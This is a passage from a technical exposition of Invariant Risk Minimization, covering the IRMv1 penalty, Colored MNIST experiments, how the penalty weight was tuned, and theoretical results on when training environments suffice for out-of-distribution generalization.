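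One permitted value is $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which ignores every feature except the first. A single feature is then enough, and $w$ becomes the number 1. This looks too good to be true, because the "representation" has shrunk to the prediction itself. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it works for linear models with convex, differentiable risks. Let the vector $v$ hold the coefficients of the whole predictor. Some linear representation, with a classifier on top that is optimal in every environment, produces $v$ if and only if

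$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the coefficients grow in proportion. The condition therefore holds if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in any environment.

In the rainfall example this is easy to solve. For a predictor $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$, the condition becomes

$$s\left[(v_1+v_2)^2 + v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\right] + v_2^2 = 0.$$

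For each $s$ the solutions form an ellipse. If the equation holds for both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the bracket and $v_2^2$ must both be zero, which leaves only $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The first is the predictor that always outputs zero, and the second is the regression on rainfall. The second has lower risk and therefore a lower objective value. With more variables the solutions form surfaces with several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The problem is therefore non-convex, so gradient descent can end at different solutions depending on where it starts.

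The last step extends the penalty to other losses. For squared loss, the mismatch in the normal equations is half the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. That gradient exists for any differentiable loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues use it directly:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

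This is IRMv1. Here $\Phi$ is the entire network, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1, included only so that the software can differentiate with respect to it. If the network has one output per class, the same $w$ multiplies all of them.

The penalty takes little compute because it tests much less than the original constraint. It checks only whether scaling all the outputs up or down together would lower the risk in each environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A network that outputs zero everywhere passes, even where the average label is not zero. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to eliminate such predictors, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could survive both terms. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that some can.

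### Two features and coloured digits

The standard test of IRMv1 is easiest to follow in a model with two binary features, which Kamath and colleagues also use. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature differs from the label at rate $a$ in every environment. A spurious feature differs from it at rate $b$, which varies by environment. The two features are independent given the label.

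Colored MNIST is the image version, with the shape of a handwritten digit as the stable feature and its colour as the spurious one. Arjovsky and colleagues make each image in three steps:

1. They give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flip this label with probability 0.25, so $a = 0.25$.
3. They choose red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with probability $b$.

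| Environment | Images | Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment ($b = 0.2$) | 25,000 | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment ($b = 0.1$) | 25,000 | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment ($b = 0.9$) | 10,000 | 75% | 10% |

Flipping the labels in the second step makes the task hard. Otherwise, a network that read every digit correctly would have no use for the colour. With flipped labels, a predictor that ignores colour cannot expect to score above 75%, and colour alone does better than that in both training environments. Colour also indicates which labels are wrong, because it is based on the label after flipping.

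Kamath and colleagues work out the solutions for this setting under squared loss, defined as half the squared error. The ERM predictor uses both features but follows the colour whenever they disagree. When $b$ changes to 0.9, it is wrong 90% of the time and its average loss is 0.985. The invariant predictor has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. Always outputting zero has a loss of 0.5, so after the change the ERM predictor does worse than a model that ignores its input.

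The two-feature model omits a difficulty of the real task by supplying the digit's class as a ready-made feature. In the real task, a network has to learn to recognise digits from pixels, but can detect colour almost immediately.

### The penalty worked by hand

Take a predictor that reads only one of the two features and outputs $+h$ or $-h$ accordingly. The output is a logit, so the predictor gives its own guess a probability of $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the feature agrees with the label at rate $q$, the logistic loss with the dummy multiplier is

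$$R(w) = q\ln\left(1+e^{-wh}\right) + (1-q)\ln\left(1+e^{wh}\right),$$

and its derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$h\left(\sigma(h) - q\right).$$

The derivative is zero only when $h = 0$, which means the predictor always gives both labels a probability of one half, or when $\sigma(h) = q$, which means its confidence equals its accuracy.

For colour, $q$ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. The derivative is zero at $h = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first and at $h = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the second, so no single nonzero $h$ makes both derivatives zero. For the digit, $q$ is 0.75 in both environments, so $h = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ makes both zero.

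The digit predictor has zero penalty but a higher loss than the colour predictor, so the zero penalty alone does not guarantee it the lowest objective. ERM restricted to colour picks $h = 1.73$, which fits the pooled rate of 0.85. Its confidence is then 0.05 too high for the first environment and 0.05 too low for the second, so the derivatives are $1.73 \times 0.05 \approx 0.087$ and $-0.087$. The table compares this predictor with three others.

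| Predictor | Mean loss over the two environments | Derivatives | Sum of squared derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $h = 0$ | 0.693 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Digit only, $h = 1.10$ | 0.562 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Colour only, $h = 1.73$ | 0.423 | 0.087 and −0.087 | 0.0150 |
| Digit and colour, pooled optimum | 0.354 | 0.058 and −0.058 | 0.0067 |

IRMv1 adds up the losses of the two environments. The colour predictor's objective is $0.845 + 0.0150\lambda$ and the digit predictor's is 1.125, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The digit predictor has the lower objective only if

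$$\lambda > \frac{1.125 - 0.845}{0.0150} \approx 18.6.$$

Adjusting $h$ to account for the penalty slightly improves the colour predictor and raises the threshold to about 19.5. The pooled optimum that uses both features has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than colour alone, so the digit predictor achieves a lower IRM objective than the pooled optimum only when the penalty weight exceeds about 62.

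Even then, the digit predictor is not exactly optimal at any finite penalty weight $\lambda$. If it uses a little colour, the loss falls in proportion to the amount, while the penalty starts from zero and rises only with the square of the amount. The best predictor near it therefore always uses some colour. For large $\lambda$, the coefficient on colour is about $177/\lambda$, or 0.02 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. The penalty needs a very large weight to have much effect because the difference between 80% and 90% produces such small derivatives.

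### Estimating the penalty and scheduling its weight

Networks usually train on small random batches of data, and squaring a noisy derivative makes it too large on average. If $\hat g$ is the derivative estimated from one batch and $g$ is its true value,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^2\right] = g^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat g).$$

For the digit predictor, $g$ is zero, but $\hat g^2$ averages 0.00044 on a batch of 512 images. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 4.4, about eight times the predictor's loss. The extra term also favours outputs close to zero, since it shrinks as the magnitude of $h$ shrinks.

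Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by using two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying their derivatives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g_1\, \hat g_2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat g_1\right]\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g_2\right] = g^2.$$

The short example program in "Invariant Risk Minimization" shuffles each environment's data, computes one derivative from the even-numbered examples and another from the odd-numbered ones, and multiplies them to estimate the squared derivative in the penalty. The estimate is right on average, though a single product can be negative.

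Their released code for Colored MNIST does not do this. It uses all 25,000 images of each environment at every step and squares the derivative. The settings, as *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on a related penalty, lists them, are a three-layer network with 390 units in each hidden layer, 501 training steps and a penalty weight of 91,257. Each step runs as follows:

1. Compute the network's outputs for every image in both training environments.
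2. In each environment, compute the average logistic loss and its derivative with respect to the dummy multiplier.
3. Average the losses and the squared derivatives over the two environments, multiply the second average by the current penalty weight, and add both to a small charge for large network weights.
4. If the penalty weight is above 1, divide the total by it, which keeps the size of the gradients reasonable without moving the minimum.
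5. Update the network.

The penalty weight is 1 for the first 190 steps and then jumps to 91,257. At a weight of 1, the penalty for using colour is 0.015 against a total loss of 0.845, so the first phase is effectively ERM. After the jump, the total loss is divided by the penalty weight, which gives the ordinary loss a weight of about 1/91,000 and the penalty a weight of 1.

The worked example shows why the heavy penalty cannot be applied from the start. Suppose a network already recognises the digit and only has to raise its output from $h = 0$ to $h = 1.10$. The penalty is zero at both ends, but the squared derivative peaks at about 0.0041 near $h = 0.52$. At full weight, this creates a barrier of about 370, while crossing it reduces the loss by 0.13. A network that starts near zero would stay there. The first 190 steps move it well away from zero before the full weight is applied.

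The programmer behind an independent reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reached the same view of the schedule by trial and error. Raising the penalty gradually had left training unstable across random seeds, and too heavy a penalty made the network give the same output for every image. After seeing the official code, the programmer concluded that the key was to start with something close to ERM.

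Even with 25,000 images per environment, sampling noise matters at this penalty weight. It gives the digit predictor an average squared derivative of about 0.000009. Multiplied by the weight of 91,257, that produces a penalty of 0.83, which is larger than the predictor's loss of 0.56. A network can reduce this penalty by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling" for a similar reason, since a predictor that is invariant in the population may not be invariant in a finite sample.

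### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues ran each method on Colored MNIST ten times. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation. The greyscale model is an ERM network given the images without colour, so it cannot use the spurious feature.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
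| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

A rule based only on colour would score 85% in training and 10% at test, and ERM comes close to those scores. Its extra 2.4 points in training probably come from memorising some of the flipped labels, because even the best rule using both features would score only 85% there.

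IRMv1 loses 16.6 points of training accuracy and gains 49.8 points at test, using only the division of the images into two environments. The greyscale model is 6.1 points more accurate at test, though Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as only slightly better. IRMv1's accuracy also falls by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the greyscale model, which suggests that IRMv1 still relied partly on colour.

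Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves for different environments lay closer together for IRMv1 than for ERM. They still separated at extreme outputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images there to estimate the differences reliably. Some curves had shapes that no rescaling of the output could correct, which is a sign that a linear $w$ was too limited.

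Their other experiment used simulated data and extended the rainfall example to ten causes and ten effects of the target. They varied the simulation in three ways:

- A hidden variable influenced the causes, the target and the effects, or there was none.
- The noise that changed between environments was in the target or in its effects.
- The methods saw the variables themselves or scrambled mixtures of them.

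This gave eight settings, each with 1,000 samples from each of three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, with errors usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction was cautious, as its guarantee implies. It rejected most of the variables, so it rarely gave weight to an effect of the target but often missed a cause. The comparison puts it at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its test assumes steady noise in the target and no hidden influences, and several of the settings violate those assumptions by design.

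Both experiments are small. The Colored MNIST images are 14 pixels square, and only the reliability of a single cue changes between environments. In a note on the paper's web page, last updated in 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues say that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but they think it is too early to give up.

### How the penalty weight was chosen

Choosing $\lambda$ requires data in which the relation between colour and label differs from that in the training environments. Colour helps prediction in those environments, so choosing $\lambda$ for the highest training accuracy would turn the penalty off and return to ERM. Holding out some of the training images does not help, because colour is just as reliable in them.

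For Colored MNIST, that data came from the test environment. *Fishr* reports that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, and according to Kamath and colleagues, the search selected them by performance on the test set. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a predictor based mostly on the digit when tuned with labelled images in which the colours are reversed, but not that a user without such images could have found the same settings. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* also used accuracy in the test environment to decide when to stop training.

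In the simulated experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by the error in the noisiest of the three environments, and their code fitted the model to the other two. The choice therefore didn't depend on the final evaluation, but this method requires an additional labelled environment that differs from those used for fitting. With only two environments, as in Colored MNIST, holding one out would leave IRMv1 with a single training environment and nothing to compare it with.

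*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) tried to choose the penalty weight without test data, using a held-out fifth of the training data to select from 10,000, 33,000, 66,000 and 100,000. These candidates exclude every weight small enough for the objective to favour a colour-based predictor. The lowest is about 160 times the weight at which the digit predictor overtakes the pooled optimum. The experiment also kept the switch at step 190 from the original code, so it still used some of the information that the earlier search had drawn from the test environment.

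Later papers have reused the original settings. *Fishr* kept them unchanged for its own demonstration on Colored MNIST, and *DivIL* (2025), which studies penalties that remove too many features, used the same values for IRM, the variance penalty of REx and the *Fishr* penalty. Using identical settings makes these methods easier to compare with one another, but every comparison with ERM on this dataset that reuses them also uses a penalty weight and schedule chosen by looking at the test environment.

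## When the training environments are enough

IRM compares a handful of training environments, but its purpose is to perform well in environments that nobody has sampled. The argument that it will do so needs four premises:

1. Some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, including where the model will be used.
2. The relation between the spurious features and the label differs between the training environments.
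3. It differs in enough ways that no mixture of spurious features looks stable.
4. Training finds the most accurate of the predictors that are invariant in these environments.

Suppose at first that each environment supplies unlimited data, so that every average is exact.

Even then, no training data can establish that a relation will remain stable elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues show this with a family of environments based on the two-feature model. As a parameter $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1/4, the rate at which the spurious feature disagrees with the label rises from 0 to 0.3, while the other feature's error rate stays at 0.1. Beyond 1/4, the spurious feature's error rate stays at 0.3 while the other's climbs towards 1. Someone who trained on all of the infinitely many environments below 1/4 would still pick the feature that later fails.

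Kamath and colleagues rule out such breaks by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs, then for almost any two environments, a representation that is invariant across both is invariant across the whole family.

Splitting a dataset can also destroy a stable relation, so Arjovsky and colleagues warn against splitting on arbitrary variables. In the rainfall example, suppose an analyst takes the records with $s = 10$ and separates those with a gauge reading above zero from the rest. Where the rainfall variable is zero, the average river level was zero before the split, but it is now 2.4 in one half and −2.4 in the other. Rainfall is therefore no longer an invariant feature.

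### Counting environments in linear problems

The main theorem in the 2019 paper concerns the third premise. It covers linear regression in which the label depends on stable variables $Z_1$ and the input is a linear mixture of these with spurious variables $Z_2$:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e\beta + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = (Z_1^e, Z_2^e)\,S.$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, but it may correlate with $Z_2^e$, which is why ERM would use the spurious variables. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from the input. Unlike the theory behind invariant causal prediction, the theorem does not require normally distributed data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

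Let $d$ be the number of inputs and let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of them. The environments are in "linear general position" of degree $r$ if there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and if, for every nonzero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[X^{e\top}X^e\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^{e\top}\varepsilon^e\right]\right\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} > d - r.$$

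The expression in braces is half the gradient of the squared error for a predictor whose coefficients differ from the true ones by $x$. The condition therefore requires that, for every wrong predictor, the gradients from the environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions. A classifier on top of $\Phi$ can be optimal in an environment only if $\Phi$ discards that environment's gradient, since otherwise adjusting the classifier would lower the risk. But a representation of rank $r$ discards only $d - r$ dimensions, so every wrong predictor is suboptimal in at least one environment. A representation of rank $r$ that is invariant in training is therefore invariant everywhere.

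We can find the required number of environments by counting equations. With $m$ environments there are $m$ gradients, and they span at most $d - r$ dimensions only if $r(m - d + r)$ independent equations hold. The vector $x$ has $d$ adjustable coordinates, so it can generally satisfy at most $d$ equations. Once $r(m - d + r)$ exceeds $d$, or equivalently $m > d - r + d/r$, no wrong predictor satisfies them all except by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero if the environments' covariances vary freely.

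With 100 input variables, a representation of rank 1 needs more than 199 environments, one of rank 10 needs more than 100, and one of rank 90 needs at least 12. A representation that keeps more of the input therefore needs fewer environments, but the IRM objective does not control the rank.

These numbers can be far higher than necessary. The rainfall example has two inputs, so a representation of rank 1 would need more than three environments, yet two were enough. Adding more values of $s$ would never put the example in linear general position. For the predictor that always outputs zero, the gradients in all environments are multiples of $(1, 2)$, so this predictor always passes the invariance test, and only its higher risk rules it out. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are pessimistic and conjecture that two environments often suffice because, in many problems, only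 the causal features can match in both environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a classification problem. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with fixed probabilities, and hidden features follow normal distributions around means that depend on the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

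The stable features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ do not. The function $f$ turns both into the observed input without losing information, as a camera might turn shape and landscape into pixels. If $f$ is linear, the best solution to the IRM problem is the best predictor from the stable features if and only if the number of environments $E$ satisfies

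$$E > d_e.$$

With $E$ no greater than $d_e$ and linearly independent means, IRM prefers a predictor that uses spurious features.

Suppose there are two training environments and three features, each with variance 1. The stable feature has mean $y$, where $y$ is the label. The two spurious features have means $2y$ and $y$ in the first environment, and $y$ and $2y$ in the second. Neither spurious feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments. The sum alone predicts the label correctly 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone. Using the sum and the stable feature together raises accuracy to 99%. IRM selects this combination because it is invariant across both environments and has the lowest risk. If both spurious features then change sign in a new environment, accuracy falls to 7%.

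A third environment in which both spurious features have mean $y$ would show that their sum is not stable, because its mean there is only $2y$. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the $d_e$ spurious features must satisfy, and a solution exists until there are more equations than weights. The new environment also has to change the sum's mean, and one where the features have means $3y$ and 0 would leave it at $3y$.

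The linear threshold is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' result that almost any two environments can be enough. They assume finitely many inputs, so there are only finitely many ways to group inputs into features, and a chance match between environments is unlikely. Continuous features can be combined with any weights, so some choice of weights can produce a match.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also compare their threshold with the earlier one. If the input has exactly $d_c$ stable and $d_e$ spurious dimensions and the representation keeps only the stable ones, the 2019 formula requires more than $d_e + d_e/d_c$ environments, slightly more than theirs. The gap is much wider when a few hidden features produce a photograph with many thousands of pixels, because the 2019 formula grows with the number of pixels. But even under the lower threshold, a problem with 100 spurious dimensions needs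 101 environments, far more than most datasets have.

### A representation that is invariant only near the training data

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend the counting argument to the nonlinear representations that neural networks learn, with each environment removing one degree of freedom. They reported that they could neither formulate a nonlinear version of general position nor prove that it usually holds.

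Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the counting intuition itself fails here. In their model with an arbitrary $f$, they construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Around the mean of the spurious features in each training environment, for each label, draw a ball that contains nearly all the examples from that environment with that label.
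2. For an input whose spurious features lie inside one of the balls, let the representation output only the stable features.
3. For any other input, let it output the stable and the spurious features.
4. Use the ERM classifier's weights on top.

In many dimensions the balls can hold almost everything. With variance 1, an example lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean, and the distance varies little. A ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, leaves out at most a fraction

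$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min\left(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2\right)}{8}\right)$$

of the examples. For 200 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 2$, the radius is 20 and the fraction is about one in 70 billion. On all other training examples the predictor gives exactly the same output as the best stable predictor. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so even a penalty weight of 100,000 would hardly register it. On the rare examples outside the balls, the predictor has lower risk than the stable one because it can use the spurious features.

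Examples from a new environment can fall almost entirely outside the balls. With ten training environments and the same 200 dimensions, if the new mean is at least 62.4 away from every training mean and its mirror image, the theorem guarantees that the predictor agrees with ERM on at least 99.95% of the new examples. If the spurious features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, and the ERM weights were reasonably predictive in each training environment, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that several alternatives to IRM, including the variance penalty of REx, fail in the same way.

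The theorem proves that this predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn where the balls are and switch off the spurious features inside them, for almost no gain in training. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The environments in Colored MNIST do overlap, since red and green occur in all of them. The construction is more worrying for a hospital whose scanner produces images unlike any in the training set, because comparing the training hospitals does not constrain the model on such images. The guarantee would return if the training environments covered all the possible ones, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or group DRO to do equally well then.

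*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2024) proves that a solution to the exact, two-level IRM problem also minimises the highest risk over all environments, under conditions on the training distributions and the dimension of the feature space. This is consistent with the construction above, which satisfies the invariance constraint only approximately and exploits the penalised objective. The guarantee doesn't cover IRMv1, whose constraint is weaker even with an infinite penalty weight.

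### Predictors that pass the IRMv1 test without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found predictors that are not invariant but still pass the scaling test in the IRMv1 penalty. Their example uses the two-feature model with squared loss. The stable feature $x_1$ has error rate $a$ and the spurious feature $x_2$ has error rate $b_e$ in environment $e$. Write $\rho = 1 - 2a$ and $\kappa_e = 1 - 2b_e$ for their correlations with the label. For a predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the penalty is zero when

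$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\rho\kappa_e = w_1\rho + w_2\kappa_e.$$

If the equation holds in two environments with different $\kappa_e$, subtracting one version from the other leaves $2w_1w_2\rho = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the zero predictor and the stable predictor $w_1 = \rho$. But there is another:

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2\rho}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4\rho^2}}.$$

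Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the extra solutions numerically. These solutions exist when $\rho^2 > 1/2$. For a feature that is right more often than wrong, this means an error rate below about 0.146. The digits in Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRM known, have an error rate of $a = 0.25$, so this failure does not occur there, but it would if the digits were reliable enough to bring the error rate below that threshold.

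When $a = 0.1$ and the training environments have $b = 0.2$ and $b = 0.25$, one extra solution has weights of 0.625 on the stable feature and 0.331 on the spurious one. The table compares its outputs with the average label in each case.

| Features | Output | Average label, $b = 0.2$ | Average label, $b = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicate +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Stable +1, spurious −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

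The correct output differs between the environments in both rows, so the predictor isn't invariant. It is too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling every output up would correct one error and worsen the other. These two effects cancel exactly in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

The risk term then makes the wrong choice, because the extra solution has a lower total loss in training than the stable predictor.

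| Predictor | Weights on stable and spurious feature | Loss, $b = 0.2$ | Loss, $b = 0.25$ | Loss, $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 and 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.8 and 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an infinite penalty weight | 0.625 and 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

As the penalty weight grows from zero, the solution moves steadily from the first row to the last, so a heavier penalty makes the model rely *more* on the spurious feature. Extra environments don't help if their error rates $b$ are all below 0.28. For any fixed predictor, the derivative in the penalty is a straight-line function of $b$, so if it is zero at two values of $b$, it is zero at all of them. A third environment therefore cannot rule out any predictor that the first two allow.

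The failure in this case harms the model's confidence but not its decisions. All three predictors in the table take their sign from the stable feature, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these error rates. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, but its test loss was about the same as ERM's, whereas the exact solution implies it would be higher. With logistic loss, the same failure appears only when the stable feature's error rate is below about 0.077.

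A classifier $w$ that could correct each output separately, instead of scaling every output by the same number, would detect the two errors in the example. Kamath and colleagues therefore call for practical algorithms with nonlinear classifiers.

Even a method that enforces true invariance can select a poor predictor when several invariant ones exist. In another example from the same paper, two features take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the average label is 0.3 times either feature in every environment. A zero gives no information about the label. The first feature is zero a third of the time in every environment, but how often the second is zero varies. If the second feature is rarely zero in the training environments, it has the lower training loss and IRM selects it. In an environment where it is almost always zero, its loss is close to 0.5, about the same as always predicting zero, compared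 with 0.47 for the first feature. This happens even though the second feature's relation to the label is the same in every environment. Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to stay the same would avoid this, but it would also exclude useful features whenever the proportion of positive labels changes.

### When the stable features determine the label

In the examples so far, the spurious feature adds information about the label that the stable one lacks, so comparing environments can expose it. If the animal's shape already determines the label, the complete input is invariant, and the IRM constraint does not require the model to discard the landscape.

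Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A stable feature $z_1$ might always equal the label, +1 or −1, while a spurious feature $z_2$ equals it in 85% of cases overall. The score $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ always has the right sign, because the second term is too small to reverse the first. Its error rate is zero in every training environment, so no classifier can improve on it and it passes the invariance test. Neither ERM nor IRM favours $z_1$ alone over this score. If the spurious feature later becomes three times as large and always has the opposite sign to the label, the score is $-0.5$ times the label and every prediction is wrong.

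Their remedy is to add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information among those that predict equally well. They measure information by entropy. In the example, $z_1$ takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of 1 bit, while $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.61 bits, so the method keeps $z_1$. Because entropy is hard to estimate, they use the variance of the features as a substitute in training.

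The bottleneck complements invariance but cannot always replace it. When the stable feature is noisy, as in Colored MNIST, a low-entropy representation can consist of the colour alone, and only comparing environments shows that the colour is unstable. The bottleneck also cannot help if the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly in training, because both features then have 1 bit of entropy and zero error, and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

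Ahuja and colleagues also show that classification needs stronger restrictions on how environments may differ than linear regression does. A regression line fitted on a short range determines the prediction everywhere. In classification, different boundaries can correctly separate the same finite set of training examples, yet disagree on test examples whose stable features take values far from those in training.

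### How much data the comparison needs

With finite data, sampling noise makes even a stable relation appear to vary across environments. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments where the stable feature has an error rate of 0.25 and the spurious feature has error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. IRM finds the stable predictor. To imitate sampling noise, they then change the stable feature's error rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and make similar changes to the spurious feature's. Now only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the scalar condition exactly. On the altered environments, IRMv1 behaves well at small penalty weights, then switches abruptly to the zero predictor as the weight rises. The weight must therefore be high enough to discourage use of the spurious feature, but not so high that it penalises noise in the stable one.

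How much data this takes depends on how much the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, express the difference as a number $\gamma$. For each spurious feature $j$ and each value $x$ of the stable features, let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and lowest average of that spurious feature across environments. Then

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\right]},$$

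where $X_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the stable features. If environments differ only by shifting the averages of the spurious features, $\gamma$ is simply the largest shift in any one feature.

Their main statistical result concerns a linear model with normal noise, in which each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise and the multiple varies by environment. The input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are stable, and the task is to find the stable ones. If all the multiples are the same in every environment, $\gamma$ is zero and no amount of data is enough, because the environments have identical distributions. Otherwise there is a critical number of examples per environment,

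$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters needed to specify which $k$-dimensional subspace is stable. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, every estimator has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice $n^*$, the squared error of a good estimator falls in proportion to $1/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$, where $n$ is the number of examples per environment.

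Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data requirement. If the same law applied to the pictures of cows, replacing two countries where 80% and 90% of cows are on grass with two where 60% and 90% are would triple the difference and cut the requirement to a ninth. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

Under this theorem, greater diversity reduces the number of examples needed but not the minimum number of environments. Because $\gamma$ measures only the largest difference in a single feature, it can be high while some combinations of spurious features never change. The theorem therefore also requires variation in every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues note that this takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments, where $d - k$ is the number of spurious dimensions. This is the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues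 give in different notation. The theorem also assumes that the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, which is false in the rainfall example, and that the problem is well behaved near the correct answer.

Simulations suggest that fewer environments can be enough if the features come as separate columns instead of unknown mixtures. Zhou and colleagues generated data with 20 features, 4 of them stable by default, and used 4 environments, while the theorem would require 17. They measured the share of stable features that a method correctly selected.

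| Change | Share selected before | Share selected after |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sample size from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Stable features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking 4 of the 20 features at random would also select 20% of the stable ones on average, so at $\gamma = 0.1$ the method did no better than chance.

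On real data nobody knows which features are spurious, so Zhou and colleagues propose a proxy. They compute the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments, then take the median of these ranges. A low median suggests that collecting different environments may be more useful than collecting more examples. But the median can mislead. If only one feature in ten is spurious, its correlation may vary widely between environments without affecting the median.

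### Invariances that may be too hard to compute

Even with enough data and environments, finding the stable features may take unreasonably long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search would identify the stable direction from a number of examples polynomial in the problem's size, but any polynomial-time algorithm that found it would contradict an assumption about computational hardness.

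The construction starts with a hypothetical source of data $(Z, Y)$. The label $Y$ depends on the many features in $Z$ only through one hidden combination of a few of them. To this, Zhou and colleagues add a single spurious feature,

$$W^e = \mu^e Y + \text{noise},$$

with a different multiplier $\mu^e$ in each environment. The stable direction is then the hidden combination. Two environments are enough to expose $W$, and $\gamma$ can be large, so the difficulty has nothing to do with a lack of diversity.

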